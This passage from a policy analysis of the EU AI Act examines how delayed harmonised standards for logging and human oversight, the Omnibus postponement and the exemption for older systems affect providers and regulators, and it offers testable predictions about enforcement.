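The Commission proposed tying the start of the duties to the availability of standards. The duties would have begun six months after it decided that enough standards or other support existed for Annex III systems, and twelve months after such a decision for Annex I products. The dates now in the law would have been the latest possible start dates. The Parliament and the Council kept those dates but dropped the link to standards.

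For tachographs and cosmetic fillers, the EU tied the start of a duty to its specification, so nobody faced the duty without one. Doing the same for AI would have let the Commission decide when the law started while also approving its standards, and firms might have had only six months' notice. Recital 40 instead asks the Commission to have support ready "in due time", but the duties start on the fixed dates even if the Commission misses that goal.

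The link would probably have changed little. If the Commission cites the last important standard after 2 June 2027, six months' notice would end after 2 December, and the duties would begin on the same day as they do now.

### Machinery and other products

Legislators moved machinery out of the AI Act's main regime to avoid overlap with the Machinery Regulation. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to that regulation by 2 August 2028. The Parliament and the Council will each have two months to object to them, and either can extend that period to four months. To be safe, the Commission therefore needs to adopt the text by about the end of March 2028.

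The AI Act's standards still matter to machine makers. Until the Commission cites AI standards under the Machinery Regulation, a maker that follows the ones cited under the AI Act is presumed to conform with the new machinery requirements. A late logging standard would therefore affect makers of robots as well as makers of recruitment software.

For other Annex I products, the Commission must decide by 2 August 2027 where existing product law already protects people as well as the AI Act does. It can then limit the AI Act's requirements, including those on logs and oversight, for those products. Until it decides, a medical device maker can't be sure which requirements it will have to meet.

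The Commission must also request further standards or similar documents that help firms comply with the AI Act and a product law together. Legislators want these to build on standards already cited under both laws. Drafters can't finish the joint documents on logs or oversight until the underlying AI standards exist, so the standards work will probably take longest for products covered by both laws.

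### Systems already on sale

The Omnibus also clarified which older systems are exempt from the new duties. Under Article 111(2), the high-risk rules apply to a system first sold before the rules' start date only if its design changes significantly after that date. Legislators explained in recital 39 that this exemption covers the whole "type and model". A provider that lawfully sells one copy of its recruitment software in November 2027 can therefore keep selling the same model to new customers for years without meeting the high-risk requirements.

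That is generous by the standards of EU product law, where "placing on the market" normally refers to each individual item, as the Commission's Blue Guide explains. Somebody could therefore argue that a copy sold in 2029 is a new product, despite the recital. A court would probably reject that argument, because legislators amended the article and wrote the recital together, with the stated aim of settling the question.

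How much a provider may change is less clear. Article 111(2) refers to "significant changes", but recital 39 allows further sales as long as the design "remains unchanged". Retraining the same model every month on new applications falls somewhere between correcting a spelling mistake on a screen, which surely does not matter, and replacing the model that scores the CVs, which surely does.

An inspector would first have to establish when the provider sold the first copy of the system and what it has changed since. If the system is exempt, the AI Act has not required the provider to keep the technical documentation that would show this.

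The exemption covers "operators", which includes deployers as well as providers. A bank using an exempt system therefore does not have to assign a competent overseer or keep logs under the AI Act. The Act's bans still apply, as do discrimination and data protection law.

Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the systems' design has not changed. A police force that buys a face-matching system in 2027 can therefore use it for more than two and a half years before it must comply. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect. This is right for new systems, but existing public ones have until 2030, and private ones whose design has not changed have no deadline.

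The conditions are much looser than those for older medical devices, whose makers had to apply for certification by a set date to get extra time. The conditions also make part of the postponement permanent. Recruitment software first sold in March 2027 would have had to comply under the original dates, but its provider can now sell it unchanged indefinitely.

Many providers will lose the exemption quickly because AI software changes often. A provider that builds on another company's general-purpose model may have to update its system, since suppliers regularly retire old versions. The exemption is likely to last longest for simple scoring systems that nobody needs to update.

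### The first cited standard

EN 18286, which covers quality management systems for providers, was the first AI Act standard to enter public enquiry, on 30 October 2025. CEN and CENELEC approved it on 12 July 2026, and the citation took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert. The Commission announced it five days later, Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* reported.

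EN 18286 supports Article 17, under which a provider must have procedures for design, testing, documentation and monitoring after sale. A provider that follows the standard has good evidence that it manages these tasks properly, but it gets no presumption that its logs contain the right events or that a recruiter can oversee the software effectively. The claim in CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* that "this standard changes everything" is therefore too strong.

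The consumer organisation ANEC, which helped to draft EN 18286, wrote in CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) that the standard addresses human oversight, risk management, data quality and cybersecurity. An inspector can use it to check a company's procedure for designing oversight. But a company with a well-documented procedure can still produce a screen that gives the overseer too little information, and the inspector needs something else to judge the screen.

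The drafts on Articles 12 and 14 are further behind. The logging draft, prEN 18229-1, entered enquiry on 28 May 2026, and the oversight draft, prEN 18229-3, followed that summer. Both texts may still change.

### When the logging standard might arrive

EN 18286 took 349 days to go from the start of its enquiry to citation. If the logging standard takes as long, the Commission will cite it around 12 May 2027.

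The other method starts from the standards catalogue, which gives 30 May 2027 as the planned publication date. EN 18286 took 94 days from approval to citation, and adding that to the catalogue date gives about 1 September 2027. This may be slightly too late, because the 94 days are counted from approval, which normally comes before publication.

| Step | EN 18286 | Logging standard, counted from enquiry | Logging standard, counted from catalogue date |
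|---|---|---|---|
| Enquiry begins | 30 October 2025 | 28 May 2026 | 28 May 2026 |
| Approval or publication | 12 July 2026 | About 7 February 2027 | 30 May 2027 |
| Citation | 14 October 2026 | About 12 May 2027 | About 1 September 2027 |
| Time left before 2 December 2027 | Over 13 months | Nearly 7 months | 3 months |

The later date seems more realistic, because whoever entered the catalogue date presumably knew how the draft was progressing. For the oversight standard, the first method gives a date between mid-May and mid-August 2027, depending on when that standard's enquiry began.

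On either estimate, a logging standard would be cited by the time the Annex III duties begin, but providers would have little time to use it. Makers of connected radio equipment had six months between the citation of EN 18031 and the start of their duties, and trade associations have said firms typically need a year to design and test products for new rules. A provider that waits for the standard before designing its logs could easily run out of time. Makers of Annex I products would have at least eleven months to use the standard.

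Both estimates rest on a single precedent, and probably an easy one, because quality management is an old subject and companies already had models for it in other industries. The logging committee, by contrast, has to decide which events matter for systems as different as credit scoring and face matching. If the enquiry produced hundreds of technical objections or a negative vote, the committee may need a second round.

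The Commission's check before citation could also take longer than 94 days, because the Commission has more to dispute in a standard that defines how much a log must contain than in one about company procedures. It could also cite the logging standard with restrictions, as it did with EN 18031, which would keep the date but leave part of Article 12 uncovered.

The European Commission's 2025 request also expires on 28 February 2027, before either estimated citation date. On the first estimate, CEN and CENELEC would approve the logging standard about three weeks before the request expires, and on the second they would publish it three months afterwards. The Commission can extend the request or issue a new one, as it did in 2025, but the committee would miss its schedule if the new request added technical demands.

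The work could speed up now that CEN, CENELEC and the Commission have taken one AI standard through the whole process and legislators have set a date that only another law can change.

### Common specifications as a fallback

Article 41 of the AI Act lets the Commission write common specifications only if two conditions hold. First, the standards bodies must have refused the Commission's request for standards, missed its deadline, or delivered standards that do not comply with the request or do not adequately address fundamental rights. Second, the Commission must not have cited a standard for the requirement concerned and must not expect to cite one "within a reasonable period".

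For logs and oversight, the first condition has been easy to meet since CEN and CENELEC missed the 31 August 2025 deadline. The second is harder to meet. A logging standard is due in 2027, so the Commission would struggle to argue that it expects none within a "reasonable period", though the Act does not define that phrase.

The fallback may therefore become available too late to help. If the logging draft fails in spring 2027, the second condition would be easier to meet, but the Commission would still have to inform the committee of national officials that deals with standards, consult the AI Act's advisory forum, draft the specifications and get member states' experts to approve them, all before December. The Commission wrote common specifications for HIV tests fairly quickly because older ones existed, but for AI logs the obvious starting point would be the failed draft.

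Common specifications would have much the same legal force as they do for medical devices. The Commission would have to repeal them, or the overlapping parts, once it cited a standard on the same subject. A provider that designed its logs for a common specification in 2027 might therefore have to revise them a year later.

In September 2025 the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission whether it would consider common specifications to replace deficient AI standards. By early December 2026 the Commission had adopted none for the high-risk requirements, and it does not appear to have published a draft. Providers can't yet plan around any work it has started privately.

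### Guidelines

The Commission has also been late with guidelines, which it can write without a standards committee. It missed the February 2026 deadline for guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. The law firm Arthur Cox reported that a draft was available by June. The delay matters because providers need to know whether they must keep logs before they decide what to record in them.

| Guidelines | Relevance to logs and oversight | Date |
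|---|---|---|
| Which systems are high-risk | Decide who has the duties | Due 2 February 2026; draft available by June 2026 |
| Applying Articles 8 to 15, 25 and 26 | Cover both duties directly, for providers and deployers | No deadline in the Omnibus |
| Combining the AI Act with other product laws | Help makers of Annex I products avoid duplicate work | 1 August 2027 |
| Monitoring plans after sale, with a voluntary template | Cover how providers collect and use data from their systems | 2 September 2027 |

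Guidelines on Articles 12, 14 and 26 would be the most useful to inspectors, but they have no deadline. Legislators did extend them to deployers' duties, which should help with disputes over whether the software or the bank's staffing caused a failure of oversight. The guidelines might also lead two national authorities to ask for the same evidence.

### The dispute over the delay

Industry mainly argues that a firm should not have to design a product before it knows how an authority will judge it. Rebuilding a logging function to meet a standard published a year later costs money, especially for a small provider. Legislators largely accepted this argument in the Omnibus, writing that late standards had made compliance "heavier than expected".

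But the argument is weaker for most Annex III systems than it was for radio equipment in 2017, because providers of these systems never need a notified body. Legal uncertainty would have burdened them, but probably less than waiting for a certificate.

The changing law and the novelty of the work, which the Commission acknowledged in its second request, partly explain the standards bodies' delay. They began with a draft of the Act and received a request matching the final text only in June 2025, more than ten months after the Act entered into force. But their committees were also slow, and by the second request they had worked for two years without getting a single draft to enquiry.

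Opponents of the postponement were more concerned about the people whom AI systems assess. More than a hundred civil society groups and trade unions opposed the Commission's digital package in November 2025 as a rollback of rights. An applicant rejected by a biased system in early 2027 cannot rely on the duties that should have applied by then. The exemption for existing systems strengthens this objection because it makes some of the loss of protection permanent. Standards are also voluntary, and the EU has enforced essential requirements without them before.

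Before the delay, the consumer group BEUC had raised a more basic objection in *For a standardisation governance act* (2024), arguing that product laws should be detailed enough to leave standards bodies little discretion. It also wanted the Commission's internal scrutiny board to check that proposals do not delegate lawmaking to those bodies. On this view, the problem with Article 14 is that legislators left private committees to decide what "effectively" means, which would be a problem even if the standard had arrived on time.

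BEUC's remedy would give inspectors more to check against, as the list of log contents for biometric systems does. However, legislators would have to settle technical questions themselves, the slow method that the EU abandoned in 1985. This might be practical for a short list of log entries, but the Parliament and the Council seem unlikely to agree on how much explanation a recruiter needs.

### The Ombudsman's inquiry

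Critics have also objected to how the standards bodies work. In July 2025 an NGO complained to the Ombudsman that the Commission was not doing enough to make the drafting of AI standards transparent, inclusive and accountable. Ongoing projects are confidential, as ETUC notes in its newsletter, so outsiders find it hard to follow what the committees are deciding.

The Court of Justice ruled in March 2024 that an overriding public interest justifies giving the public access to harmonised standards. The case concerned finished standards, and once a standard is finished, representatives of applicants or workers can no longer influence which events the log must record.

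In its reply, which the European Ombudsman published, the Commission pointed to the checks it makes before citing a standard. The Ombudsman, Anjinho (2026), wrote back in April 2026 that her team needed to meet Commission officials. She wanted to know whether the Commission had legal means to require more transparency from the standards bodies, and how it would handle requests for documents about the process.

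The European Ombudsman closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). She found that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, that its review of standards before citing them was meaningful, and that it was working to involve civil society more. She still encouraged it to press the bodies for more transparency and made several suggestions, which her office publicised two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

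The suggestions do not bind the Commission, and the Commission does not run CEN or CENELEC. The suggestions also come when both bodies are under pressure to finish and are allowed to skip the second vote. Wider access to drafts could bring more objections and further delay the logging and oversight standards. It could also reveal a flaw while the committee can still correct it, rather than during the Commission's review, when a correction might take months that providers no longer have.

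## What the precedents predict for AI logs

Two draft standards deal with logging under the AI Act. The Commission would cite the European one, prEN 18229-1, for Article 12. Much of the technical content comes from the international one, ISO/IEC 24970. Both leave the choice of which events to log mostly to the provider, so authorities will often have to judge that choice even after the Commission cites the European standard.

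### The European draft

The May 2026 draft of CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1* defines an event as almost any change of state or circumstances, including an expected change that does not happen. A new sensor reading, a fall in accuracy and a change in security status all count. No system could usefully record all of these events, so the provider has to choose which ones to log.

The choice of which events to log starts from risk management. The provider identifies hazardous situations, meaning circumstances that expose people to a possible source of harm, and works out which events would help someone analyse them. Harm includes interference with fundamental rights, even if the person affected doesn't know about it, so this covers discrimination by recruitment software. The provider also has to keep reassessing its choice of events.

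The draft groups events by the purposes in Article 12, such as spotting risks, and has separate clauses for remote biometric identification. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German standards body's contents list for the draft, also lists a table summarising the events to log. The grouping should help inspectors check which recorded events serve each purpose.

The provider also uses a table of hazard characteristics to decide how much traceability its system needs. If a harm is irreversible, for example, the provider must keep the logs until someone can identify the harm and trace its cause, which could take much longer than the Act's six-month minimum.

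According to the draft, traceability under Article 12 means being able to reconstruct from the logs how the system was working. The reconstruction must be good enough for an authority or the provider to verify that the system matched the version on sale and stayed within its intended purpose. This aim is clearer than the Act's "appropriate" traceability, but it is limited, because recruitment software can meet both conditions and still reject a well-qualified applicant by mistake.

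### ISO/IEC 24970 and the other standards it needs

CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970*, a draft of November 2025, sorts the triggers for a log entry into three groups. The first is normal operation, where software errors, unusual inputs and user requests trigger entries. The second is automated monitoring, which triggers an entry when it detects bias, an attack or model drift (a gradual loss of fit between the model and the data it receives). The third is human oversight, and DIN's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2025), the contents list for this draft, shows a single short clause on it.

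The information VDE lists for recording mostly concerns errors. It includes error codes, severity, the failed operation and the recovery steps, along with timestamps, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user IDs. Third parties may see the logs only if they have permission and can store the logs securely and delete them when they no longer need them.

The draft lets providers choose the log format. An entry can be a structured record, a written note or a screenshot, and providers don't have to follow the sample data model in the annex. Instead, their documentation must explain and justify their criteria for choosing events, the accuracy of their timestamps and any limits they set for storage or privacy reasons. The drafters chose this flexibility because they think developers can't fully know what is worth logging until the system is running.

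An early proposal for the European committee, *AI system logging*, went further and would have defined the log format itself, with machine-readable schemas and perhaps a free software library. BSI, the British standards body, published it for comment. The proposal's author had consulted AI auditors, who reported problems with how firms defined their metrics and sent technical data.

According to Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, the work was deliberately divided so that ISO/IEC 24970 supplies the technical foundation and prEN 18229-1 connects it to the law. This avoids writing the same standard twice but leaves prEN 18229-1 incomplete on its own. A provider that follows it must also follow parts of ISO/IEC 24970, EN 18286 on quality management, and prEN 18228 on risk management.

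Only EN 18286 already has a citation. ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft by June 2026, and DIN's project page *Artificial intelligence* lists it with a 2026 date. The risk management standard is more worrying because providers need it to choose which events to log, and it entered public enquiry only in May 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026).

### Two logs and one rejected applicant

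Suppose two banks use recruitment software from different providers. Provider A's log records the application number, the score and the time. Provider B's log also records the software version, the data extracted from the CV, the shortlist cut-off, when a recruiter opened the application and when the system sent a rejection email.

A woman with ten years' experience applies to both banks. Each bank's system scores her 64, below the bank's cut-off of 70. She complains that the software counted only the three years since her career break.

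| Question | Provider A's log | Provider B's log |
|---|---|---|
| Did the software score her application? | Yes | Yes |
| Did the cut-off exclude her? | The log alone does not show this | Yes, because 64 is below 70 |
| Did the software misread her CV? | The log alone does not show this | Yes, if the extracted data show three years |
| Could a recruiter have intervened? | No evidence | No, if the email went out two seconds after the score; otherwise uncertain |
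| Did the software disadvantage women? | No evidence | Her record alone cannot show this |

If the bank still has the CV, Provider A could try to fill the gaps by running it through the software again. But the log does not identify the software version, so the new run might use a different model. Even a perfect rerun would only produce the same score of 64. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026) distinguishes records that let someone replay a decision from records that let someone evaluate it. To evaluate this rejection, an investigator needs to know whether the software had the right data and whether a cut-off of 70 made sense for the job.

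Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, argues that adding more entries is not enough for a log to support a legal finding about particular events. In Janssen's view, the log must label events in a way that connects them to the legal category and record the relationship on which the finding depends. For example, whether a recruiter could have intervened depends on the recruiter's authority and the time available. Provider B's log shows the time but would need one more field to show whether the recruiter had permission to reverse a rejection.

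Janssen does not claim that the two features are sufficient, since a well-labelled log can still be incomplete or false. The argument also does not cover discrimination, which is a pattern across many decisions. Janssen has planned an experiment in which expert panels try to answer such questions from three kinds of record, but has not reported results, so the argument, though fairly convincing, rests on logic alone for now.

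How much an authority could do about the complaint depends on the state of the standards.

Even without a standard, the authority can quickly establish that both logs exist. But to act against Provider A over the missing data, it has to show that the cut-off and the extracted CV data were "relevant" under Article 12. The best evidence may be Provider A's risk assessment. If the assessment lists misread CVs as a risk, Provider A will struggle to explain why its log contains nothing that would reveal one. If it does not, the authority has to challenge the assessment as well.

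An uncited ISO/IEC 24970 would give the authority a benchmark but no presumption for or against compliance. If Provider A claims to follow the standard, the authority can ask for its written justification of the events it chose to log, and a missing justification would contradict the claim. If Provider A has never claimed to follow it, the authority can use the standard only as evidence of good practice. The benchmark is also weak for this complaint, because software that misreads a CV usually does not detect the mistake and so would log an ordinary successful run.

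If the Commission had cited prEN 18229-1 and Provider A claimed to follow it, the authority would have a clear case about the missing version number, because nobody can use a log without one to verify that the software matched the version on sale. The dispute over the CV data would be about whether the provider's risk management should have identified misreading as a hazardous situation. The authority could still lose that argument, although it is narrower than one about "relevant" events and both sides would be using the same method.

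The longer retention period in prEN 18229-1 would help an applicant who complains late only if losing a chance at a job counts as irreversible harm, and a provider would surely dispute that it does.

### Logs of AI agents

An AI agent might read an applicant's CV, check a degree with another company's service and then draft the rejection. Solozobov compared four kinds of system on six parts of a good decision record, including the data available, the logic, any human override and the timing. Software with fixed rules could fill five of the six by design, while agents could fill none of them completely. Agents split one decision into many, spread the evidence across several systems and make it unclear who was responsible.

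These ratings are Solozobov's analysis of Solozobov's own schema, not measurements of real systems, and "none" seems too pessimistic for a simple agent that runs on one firm's servers. But scattered evidence is still a problem, because the company that checked the degree may hold the only record of the result and may be neither the provider nor the deployer.

Even a complete log may not show which step caused the rejection. In Mahale's artificial four-step chain, two reasonable rules for finding the responsible step gave different answers in 52 of 60 runs. One rule selects the step at which the outcome became inevitable, and the other selects the step whose own action made the difference. A provider could therefore choose the rule that put responsibility on the more convenient step. An authority would need to decide which rule applies before it asks for the log.

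### What changes without a notified body

When standards were late, radio and medical device makers could have notified bodies assess their products, but providers of recruitment software, credit scoring and most other Annex III systems have no outside assessor.

Providers won't have to wait for certificates, so a late logging standard should not take good products off the market. But inspectors will have no certificate or assessor's report to read, and no organisation will see the logs of many competing products and gradually push their providers towards producing similar evidence.

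Ordinary machines under the 1989 directive may be a better comparison than radios, because their makers also assessed their own products without a standard. There do not seem to be inspection figures from the early years to show how this affected enforcement.

Remote biometric identification could be compared with recruitment software under the AI Act, since it can require outside assessment and the Act lists the minimum contents of its logs. If its logs are better, it will be hard to tell which of these two differences was responsible.

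### Prediction 1: a late or restricted citation

The Commission will probably either cite the logging standard after 2 June 2027, less than six months before the Annex III duties begin, or withhold legal effect from some of its requirements. Providers can no longer get a full year's notice, so the remaining question is whether they will get six months.

Radio equipment is the closest precedent. Its standards were cited late and with restrictions, both in 2017 and in the case of EN 18031. The logging standard is also late, having entered enquiry more than 15 months after the due date of 12 February 2025 in its catalogue entry. The Serbian standards institute's (ISS) *naSRPS EN 18229-1:2026* (2026) records a twelve-week enquiry, which would have ended around 20 August 2026.

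Further delay is likely because prEN 18229-1 depends on other standards. ETUC reported in December 2025 that the committee's calendar set strict time limits for resolving comments but relied on assumptions about when the supporting international standards would be ready. The catalogue gives 14 June 2027 as the expected date for the European version of ISO/IEC 24970, two weeks after prEN 18229-1, which cannot work fully without it. That entry still shows the enquiry stage and may be out of date. The Commission could also object to how much freedom providers have to choose which events to log, as it objected to the update criteria in EN 18031.

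The main difference from the precedents is that the European committee wrote prEN 18229-1 to fit the AI Act, using the Act's terms and including a table that maps the standard's clauses to the law. Most medical device standards were international texts written for other purposes, so the Commission had more to object to. EN 18286, another standard written for the Act, was cited fairly quickly.

A citation on or before 2 June 2027 without any restriction on the requirements would refute the prediction. A restriction that covers only explanatory notes should not count as support for the prediction, because it would change nothing in practice.

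### Prediction 2: wide use of ISO/IEC 24970 before citation

Many providers will design their logs around ISO/IEC 24970 before it has any legal effect in the EU. Medical device makers did the same with the software standard IEC 62304, and with ISO 13485 before the EU cited it.

Providers have good reasons to start before a standard is cited. They have to build logging into their systems before December 2027, and if no cited standard covers the Act's requirements, they must state in writing how they will meet them. ISO/IEC 24970 gives them a recognised document to name. Work based on it should also remain useful after prEN 18229-1 is cited, because that standard incorporates parts of it. A firm that sells on several continents can use the same logging design everywhere.

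The comparison with medical devices is weakest here. Device makers followed IEC 62304 partly because their notified bodies expected it, and the standard was well established by then. ISO/IEC 24970 is new, and no assessor will ask a recruitment software provider about it. Large customers might create some of the same pressure. A bank could require the standard in its purchasing contracts, but a small employer probably would not think to do so.

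A joint inspection campaign could test this by recording which standards providers name in their technical documentation. The prediction fails if, among Annex III providers that designed their logs before the citation, fewer than half name ISO/IEC 24970 or its European version. A provider can name a standard without following it, so inspectors would also have to ask for the justification of events that ISO/IEC 24970 requires. This is the least certain of the five predictions, particularly for small firms.

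### Prediction 3: early cases about missing logs

In the first two years of the Annex III duties, authorities will take action more often over logs that are missing, deleted too early or impossible to retrieve than over logs that record the wrong events.

Officers checking tachograph records at company premises found many missing, and paperwork faults were the most common kind in most product campaigns. In both cases, the authority only had to compare what it found with a plain rule. The six-month minimum for keeping logs is also a plain rule. An authority that objects to the choice of events a system logs, however, has to establish which events are relevant.

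*ComplianceAtlas* (Driouich, Cao and colleagues, 2026) shows the difference in difficulty. It describes a tool that reads companies' answers to compliance questionnaires and identifies the faults. The tool sorts logging faults into five types: missing events, badly structured entries, short retention, manual logging, and no link to the software version. For retention, it only has to compare the stated period with six months, and it got every case right. A tool that searched for similar text scored 0.23 out of 1 on the same task.

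The test covered only 41 questionnaire items from nine AI systems across all subjects, and the tool read companies' descriptions of their logs rather than the logs. An authority will find retention harder to check if the provider's description is wrong. But a six-month retention rule is still easier to check than a rule that depends on what is "relevant", because it sets a number.

The main reason to doubt this prediction is that cases may start differently under the AI Act. Product inspectors usually start by buying an item or stopping a vehicle. Under the AI Act, a case may instead start when a rejected applicant complains about a particular decision, which would lead the authority straight to the log's contents. Serious incident reports could have the same effect. The campaign on powerline adapters is another reason not to expect only formal cases, since most of those adapters had compliant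 paperwork and failed in the laboratory. AI logs, though, will have no equivalent test until a standard supplies one.

The prediction fails if, by December 2029, authorities have issued at least as many orders over which events are logged as over missing, deleted or irretrievable logs. Its success would not show that the missing standard was the cause, because authorities find formal faults easier to prove even when a standard exists. A test of the cause is whether the share of cases about which events are logged rises after the standard is cited. Both tests depend on authorities publishing the legal ground for each order.

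### Prediction 4: records too different to compare

An authority that collects logs from several recruitment systems usually won't be able to answer the same basic questions from all of them. This should still be true after the standards are cited, because neither draft appears to require a common data format.

EN 18031 already lets makers of radio equipment decide which events matter for each product. Crash recorders had a fixed list of contents, but each carmaker still had to explain its own method for retrieving the data. AI logs will vary both in which events they record and in how the data is retrieved. One provider may store a score in a database and another may save a screenshot of it, and either would be an acceptable log entry under ISO/IEC 24970.

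But software is easier to convert than hardware. If two logs contain the same information in different formats, an engineer can write a program to convert one to the other. Many providers may also buy their logging tools from the same few suppliers, which could produce a common format without a law requiring one. Neither a conversion program nor a common format would help if the provider never recorded the information, as with Provider A's missing cut-off.

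A test would use logs from ten recruitment systems made by different providers. For one decision in each log, the authority would try to find the time, the software version, the score, the cut-off and whether a person reviewed the result. If it could find all five for at least eight systems without asking the provider for further records, the prediction would be wrong. The test measures whether the contents are comparable, so a difference in file format alone would not count as a failure.

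### Prediction 5: older systems without adequate logs

Some systems first sold before 2 December 2027 will still be making decisions years later with logs that would not satisfy Article 12. The Omnibus exempts them as long as their design does not change significantly.

Radio makers used the old directive until the last day they could, and medical device makers repeatedly received more time for older products. AI providers have a stronger incentive to stay under the old rules, because their exemption can last indefinitely. A provider might avoid improving an old system's logs if it thought the change could count as significant and end the exemption. Adding a few log fields probably should not count, but a cautious lawyer might advise against it.

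The main difference from medical devices is that frequent software updates will end many of the exemptions. A provider that runs its software on its own servers may add logging for all its customers at once, including those that bought the system before the deadline. The prediction therefore applies to a minority of systems, mostly simple scoring tools that customers run on their own computers.

A survey in late 2029 could settle the question. The prediction will have failed if at least nine in ten exempt systems still in use log automatically, keep those logs for at least six months, and record enough to reconstruct a decision. The survey should probably ask employers and banks what software they use and when they bought it, because providers of exempt systems may have no records.

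### A short list of log fields

Three of these problems would be smaller if every log contained the same few items. Legislators wrote such a list for biometric systems, and people who build compliance tools are already writing their own. Driouich and colleagues treat a system ID, timestamp, input reference, output, operator ID and risk flags as mandatory fields, although Article 12 contains no such list for most systems.

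For software that scores or selects people, a minimum list could contain:

- the software version
- the time of the decision
- a reference to the input data
- the output and any cut-off applied to it
- any action by a person that confirmed or changed the result

With these fields, Provider A's log would have shown that the cut-off excluded the applicant and whether a recruiter confirmed the result. An investigator could also have rerun the right version of the software if somebody had kept the CV. The fields would not explain the score or reveal discrimination. A log limited to them would hold much less personal data than one that copies every CV, which matters because most of the people it covers are rejected applicants. It would suit recruitment and credit scoring better than systems that run continuously without making separate decisions.

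The Commission could put the list in its guidelines or in a common specification. Guidelines are easier, because they don't require a standard to have failed first and the Commission can revise them as it gains experience. But a provider could ignore them and argue that its own log was appropriate, and it would have no notified body pressing it to follow them, as makers of medical devices do with their guidance.

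A common specification would put more pressure on providers, because those that departed from its list of fields would have to justify a different solution. An authority could then prove most breaches by checking the log for those fields. A narrow specification should also be quicker to write than a full logging standard, and as a public legal act it would avoid some of the secrecy in standards work that the European Ombudsman wanted the Commission to address. However, providers might record only the minimum, even where their own risk assessment pointed to other events. The specification would therefore have to cover only part of Article 12 and state this clearly.

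The Commission can't easily adopt a common specification while it still expects to cite prEN 18229-1 within a reasonable period. A practical course would be to publish the list as guidance early in 2027 and ask national authorities to request the same fields in every inspection. If the logging standard then failed or arrived well after the duties began, the Commission would have a tested text to turn into law. The list could still help if the standard arrived on time, because prEN 18229-1 leaves providers much freedom over what to record.

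## What the precedents predict for human oversight

An authority can examine a log without meeting anyone who uses the system, but human oversight also depends on the organisation using it. Two banks can buy the same recruitment software and supervise it in very different ways. A standard can help an inspector check what the provider built, but each bank hires its own recruiters and decides how many applications they review in a day.

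### Why oversight is harder to standardise

From 2014 to 2019, Poland's employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups, which received different levels of support. Advisers could override it. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *TechDispatch #2/2025* reports that advisers had too much work, too little training and no clear guidance on when to step in. Some local managers discouraged or banned overrides. An inspector who tested only the software would have missed these problems, because the override function worked.

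Good reviewers can also miss errors in cases they are never shown. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), on AI in public services, points out that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach reviewers. If recruitment software shows recruiters only the shortlist, even an excellent recruiter can't reinstate an applicant it wrongly left out.

Human oversight also has no agreed measure of success. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) argues that thresholds for effective oversight are hard to set because nobody has a ground truth for "safe enough" and effectiveness depends on technology, people and context together.

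In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) compare two ways to check compliance. One is a checklist, with which an auditor would ask whether there is a stop button, whether the overseer has had training, and whether anyone has warned the overseer about trusting the system too much. This is cheap, but a firm could pass every item and still have overseers who notice no errors. The other is an experiment in which staff supervise the system for a set time while researchers count the errors the staff catch. This measures what the law is meant to achieve, but it needs specialists, and the result may not hold in another workplace. It is also unclear whether a firm should repeat the experiment after every update or change of staff.

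Langer and colleagues suggest combining checklists and experiments, for instance by running an experiment when the checklist gives an unclear answer. They also warn that without concrete standards almost any oversight arrangement could count as compliant, since a firm can always argue afterwards that it chose the best option available.

### The draft standard

DIN published the oversight draft, prEN 18229-3, on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October. If the draft takes as long from publication as EN 18286 took from the start of its enquiry, the Commission will cite it around 22 July 2027, a little over four months before the Annex III duties begin.

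The committee has narrowed the draft twice. In December 2025, AESIA's *Human oversight guideline* (2025), from the Spanish AI supervisory agency, still referred to a single document on logging, transparency and oversight. By March 2026, the project record at ISS (2026) described Part 3 as covering transparency and oversight, and the August version covers only oversight. AESIA issued its own recommendations for use until harmonised standards arrive, so Spanish providers already have an official text to work from, but it doesn't give a presumption of conformity.

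According to DIN's contents list, a provider starts by identifying risk scenarios and the "reaction timeframe", presumably the time a person has to act before harm occurs. It then selects and documents measures of three kinds:

- **Retrospective review:** a person checks outputs after the event. This could suit recruitment software if the bank can still invite an applicant whom the system wrongly rejected.
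- **Alert-triggered intervention:** the system calls a person when it detects a problem, so it works only for problems that the system can detect.
- **Continuous monitoring:** a person watches the system while it runs, which demands the most attention.

A fatal crash in 2018 shows why the reaction time matters. According to The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, a self-driving test car alerted its driver only 0.2 seconds before it hit a pedestrian. That was too late for anyone to react. The driver was also watching a television programme on her phone, as EDPS notes, so continuous monitoring had failed too. The draft has separate clauses for cases where a person can't technically intervene in real time and for overload, which would arise if one overseer received more alerts than anyone could handle.

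The draft also has clauses on four functions that let a person intervene, all of which an inspector can test. In recruitment software, a recruiter might *disregard* a score and read the CV instead, *override* a rejection with an invitation, or *reverse* a rejection that has already gone out. A *safe state* might mean the software stops ranking people and holds new applications for manual review.

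Another clause limits the remaining risk when the deployer must carry out the oversight measures. If it is strict, it could stop a provider from selling unreliable software and telling recruiters to check everything.

The part on automation bias has one clause on awareness and one on testing. The testing clause is less than a page long, which is too short to set out a detailed test for every kind of system, so providers will probably have to design their own tests.

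The requirements for remote biometric identification are again more detailed, and include technical means to prevent the use of unreviewed matches and mechanisms to keep reviewers independent. The EDPS distinguishes between having a second reviewer check the first's decision and having two reviewers judge without seeing each other's answers. Only the latter would prevent two officers looking at the same screen from simply agreeing with each other.

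There is also an international draft, ISO/IEC 42105, whose public enquiry ended in February 2026, according to DIN's *Information technology* (2025). It is a guidance document, so it will probably be a weaker substitute than the international logging standard. A provider can cite it as good practice but will find compliance with it harder to show.

### Usability engineering as a precedent

The closest existing model for testing oversight is IEC 62366-1, the usability standard for medical devices.

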